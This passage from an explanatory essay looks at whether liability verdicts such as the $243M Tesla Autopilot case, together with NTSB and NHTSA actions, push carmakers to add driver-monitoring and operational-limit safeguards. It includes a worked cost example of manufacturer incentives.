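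The NTSB asked for replies to its recommendations within 90 days but cannot compel anyone to act on them. Ford had already promised to consider them seriously. Responses to earlier recommendations were mixed. In the same letters, the NTSB closed three of its 2017 recommendations on crash data as "unacceptable action", but it accepted the action taken on two later ones about driver monitoring. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, it had also asked six carmakers to restrict automation to the conditions it was designed for and to detect inattentive drivers better. These requests are very close to two of the safeguards that the plaintiffs said McGee's car lacked. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla did not respond to the NTSB.

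### Does liability change the design?

A large damages award might influence a manufacturer that ignores recommendations, but the two sides in the Benavides appeal disagree about whether it would encourage or discourage safety features. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such verdicts an "innovation tax". It argues that a company punished for offering one safety feature without several others will stop offering it, and that the missing features have drawbacks, such as more false braking. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an obvious interest in the answer, and neither position is evidence of what carmakers do.

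A manufacturer facing such costs could automate the fallback, make the user's job easier or write longer warnings. Warnings are the cheapest option, and failure-to-warn claims encourage manufacturers to add them. Longer warnings would have done little on Card Sound Road, because McGee had heard five warnings on that drive and already knew that stop signs were his responsibility. Defective-design claims give manufacturers a stronger reason to change the car.

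The strength of a manufacturer's incentive to add a safeguard depends on how much of the harm it pays for. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 a car on a million cars, or $20 million, and would prevent ten crashes that each cause $10 million of harm. The safeguard is clearly worth having, since it would prevent $100 million of harm. If all the victims are bystanders and juries assign the manufacturer a third of the blame, omitting the safeguard costs the company about $33 million, so it has a reason to include one. But if eight of the ten victims are drivers who recover nothing, the company pays only about $7 million, and omitting the safeguard is cheaper. Punitive damages can make up the difference, though very unpredictably.

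Moving all liability to the company, as the UK Act does for approved self-driving, gives it the strongest incentive to automate the fallback. It could also encourage manufacturers to stay at Level 2, where the car does nearly all the driving but the customer remains responsible for it. Mercedes gave up its Level 3 system because of demand and cost, so its decision isn't evidence of how liability affects manufacturers. Google removed the driver for another reason. According to Elish, its engineers had concluded that they could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person.

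A regulator prompted the clearest design change in the Tesla case. After NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, Tesla issued a recall, which one of the plaintiffs' experts thought would probably have saved Benavides Leon. The recall strengthened the controls on drivers but did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and NHTSA later counted 20 further crashes.

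Manufacturers also learn slowly from lawsuits. In the Benavides case, the parties were still arguing about the design of a 2019 car seven and a half years after the crash. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in that case. Many similar cases, however, have ended before trial, which leaves other manufacturers with few verdicts to learn from.
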